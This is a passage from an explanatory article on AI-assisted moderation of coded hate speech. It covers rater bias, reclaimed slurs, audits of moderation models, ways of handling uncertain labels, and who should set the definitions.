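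In a second experiment, 173 people rated 571 posts from existing datasets, and racist beliefs still had an effect, though a weaker one. In Sap and colleagues' comparison, Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts tracked the racism ratings of people with more racist beliefs slightly better than other people's ratings. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, and the researchers call this part a pilot study.

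A platform that hires raters without asking about their views therefore doesn't know which standard it is applying to talk about welfare. Choosing raters by their politics would not solve the problem, because conservatives could fairly object to a panel of liberals, and vice versa. Sap and colleagues recommend that researchers report raters' attitudes along with the data.

### Slurs that a community has reclaimed

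Reclaimed slurs are the reverse of dog whistles, because a hostile word becomes friendly when members of the insulted group use it among themselves. In both cases, a reader needs to know who is speaking and to whom.

In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) had 21 Black, LGBTQIA+ and female annotators judge 300 posts, 100 each for a slur against Black people, a slur against gay people and a slur against women. Each annotator judged a slur that their own community had reclaimed. They agreed little. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa that allows more than two raters, was only 0.06 for the slur against Black people, 0.15 for the one against gay people and 0.21 for the one against women. The researchers gave the annotators no training, to reduce bias, and recruited only through networks of AI researchers, so the figures may not hold for other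 people. The result still undermines the assumption that members of a targeted group will agree on one correct answer.

In November 2026, *Policy Over Purpose*, by Chance and Chang, used these posts to audit Perspective and eight AI systems, four built for moderation and four general models such as GPT-4o. Each system had to classify the slur as reclaimed or derogatory, and Chance and Chang compared its answers with the annotators' majority vote. Overall kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, and for the slur against Black people it was negative for nearly every system. The majority vote was "reclaimed" for about 59 percent of posts, so always answering "reclaimed" would have matched it more often than most of the systems did.

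Models with written policies did not reliably make better decisions. The policy of Llama Guard 3, Meta's moderation model, covers text that demeans or dehumanizes people for characteristics such as race. Read literally, this description does not fit friendly uses of a slur, but the model frequently flagged them as hate. WildGuard, which was designed to screen requests to chatbots, flagged every reclaimed use.

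The researchers then added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt, which helped some models but made Llama 3 and WildChat worse. Adding a line that allowed reclaimed language raised the F1 score of Google's ShieldGemma for reclaimed uses from 0.45 to 0.64, mainly because the model became more lenient toward all the posts, not better at telling them apart. The models that explained their answers repeated the wording of the definitions whichever label they chose. So most of these systems neither followed a written policy consistently nor identified how the speaker was using the word.

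The audit probably makes the models look somewhat worse than they were. Annotators had to assume that the author belonged to the community, but the basic prompt did not mention this. The prompt with definitions did, so some of the improvement may have come from giving the models the same instruction as the annotators. The majority vote is also an unreliable standard when the annotators hardly agree. The audit is new, but the models are older, including GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Gemma 2.

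### Working with uncertain judgments

A moderator can still use a model on coded speech, provided that its answer is not treated as a verdict.

The easiest improvement is to give the model the context a careful annotator would look up. In one 2019 case, a user listed facts about the Parkland school shooter, including the swastika on his gun, and a second user replied that the area had a large Jewish population. One annotator read the reply as a hint that Jews had suppressed the story. But the second user's earlier tweets often denounced bigotry, so they were more likely pointing out that the shooter had targeted Jews. In Wiedemann and Wehrend's test, including authors' names helped Llama 3.3 slightly but made little difference to models from 2026. A full thread might help more. The speaker's history should count only when the sentence itself is ambiguous.

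A moderator can also ask a model for both readings, with the evidence for each and the missing fact that would decide between them. For the Weinstein tweet, this would have produced the two readings that the researchers found only on closer inspection. Sap and colleagues argue that explaining what a post implies would help moderators more than a bare score, and *xList-Hate* (2026) replaces the overall verdict with a checklist. We lack direct evidence that asking for two readings improves decisions about coded speech. In the slur audit, different models gave very similar explanations even where their labels differed, so a fluent explanation is weak support for a label. Moderators should check that each explanation refers to something in the post.

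A third option is a "cannot tell" answer. Jikeli and colleagues offered annotators "I don't know" in 2021 but counted it as "not antisemitic" in the final labels, so a model trained on them can't learn which posts were unclear. That information is worth keeping because disagreement isn't always due to carelessness. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined posts on the border between hateful and merely offensive. Among pairs of annotators who chose different labels, 73 percent had highlighted largely the same words but drew the line between the two categories in different places.

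Researchers have tried to train models on such disagreements. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes training on the majority's label, on the proportion of annotators who chose each label, or on each annotator's answers separately. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, none of these three methods made a model more accurate on the disputed posts, but one produced a model that was suitably unsure about them, which is enough for a "cannot tell" answer. Asking a general model how confident it is may not work, since Zhang and colleagues found that the confidence of older models did not reliably predict their mistakes.

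Chance and Chang recommend having people review cases that depend on context, but this is slow. Jikeli and colleagues found that annotators needed one to two minutes per tweet and could rarely label more than 100 a day before their work suffered. If 1 percent of 10,000 posts were coded, the hypothetical detector described earlier would flag 585. At 100 a day, two people reviewing every flagged post would each need nearly six days, not counting any discussion. A platform could save time by reviewing only posts on which several models disagree, but it would miss errors the models share, such as the 260 tweets that all eight models in the Indiana test got wrong.

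### Who should choose the definition?

The published definitions leave many of the remaining cases to judgment, so reviewers need a rule for them. Platforms now usually write that rule. They see the posts, can test a rule before enforcing it, and can revise it within days when a code changes. But they answer mainly to owners and advertisers. The choice of software can also matter more than the written rule. Chance and Chang found such large differences between systems that how a post is treated may depend on which supplier the platform uses.

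A legislature could set one standard for every platform, and courts could hear appeals from people whose posts were removed. The objection to this is strongest for central banks, trade deals and welfare, because criticizing them is criticizing the government. Officials who define coded hatred would be deciding which of their critics to silence, as China's censors already do.

The targeted group bears the harm and is often the first to recognize a code. But its members can disagree, as the annotators of reclaimed slurs did. The one Jewish annotator in the 2019 study flagged slightly fewer tweets than her non-Jewish partner. If the group decided what counts, somebody would still have to choose who speaks for it, and Jewish organizations disagree about the IHRA definition. People likely to be wrongly accused, such as critics of banks, would also need a say.

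If users could choose their own filters, a person who dislikes all talk of *globalists* could hide it without silencing anyone. But a filter protects only the person who turns it on, and believers in a Rothschild conspiracy would leave it off. Personal filters may also inherit partisan bias. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025), researchers gave two models left-wing or right-wing personas, and each persona was better at spotting hate against its own side.

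Personal filters seem best suited to sentences like the one about international bankers running the Federal Reserve, because a wrong guess hides the post from one reader instead of removing it for everyone. They work poorly for "The Rothschilds control the world", which is antisemitic under all the main definitions. A platform could remove that sentence under a rule that applies to everyone, as long as the rule exempts people who quote it to object.
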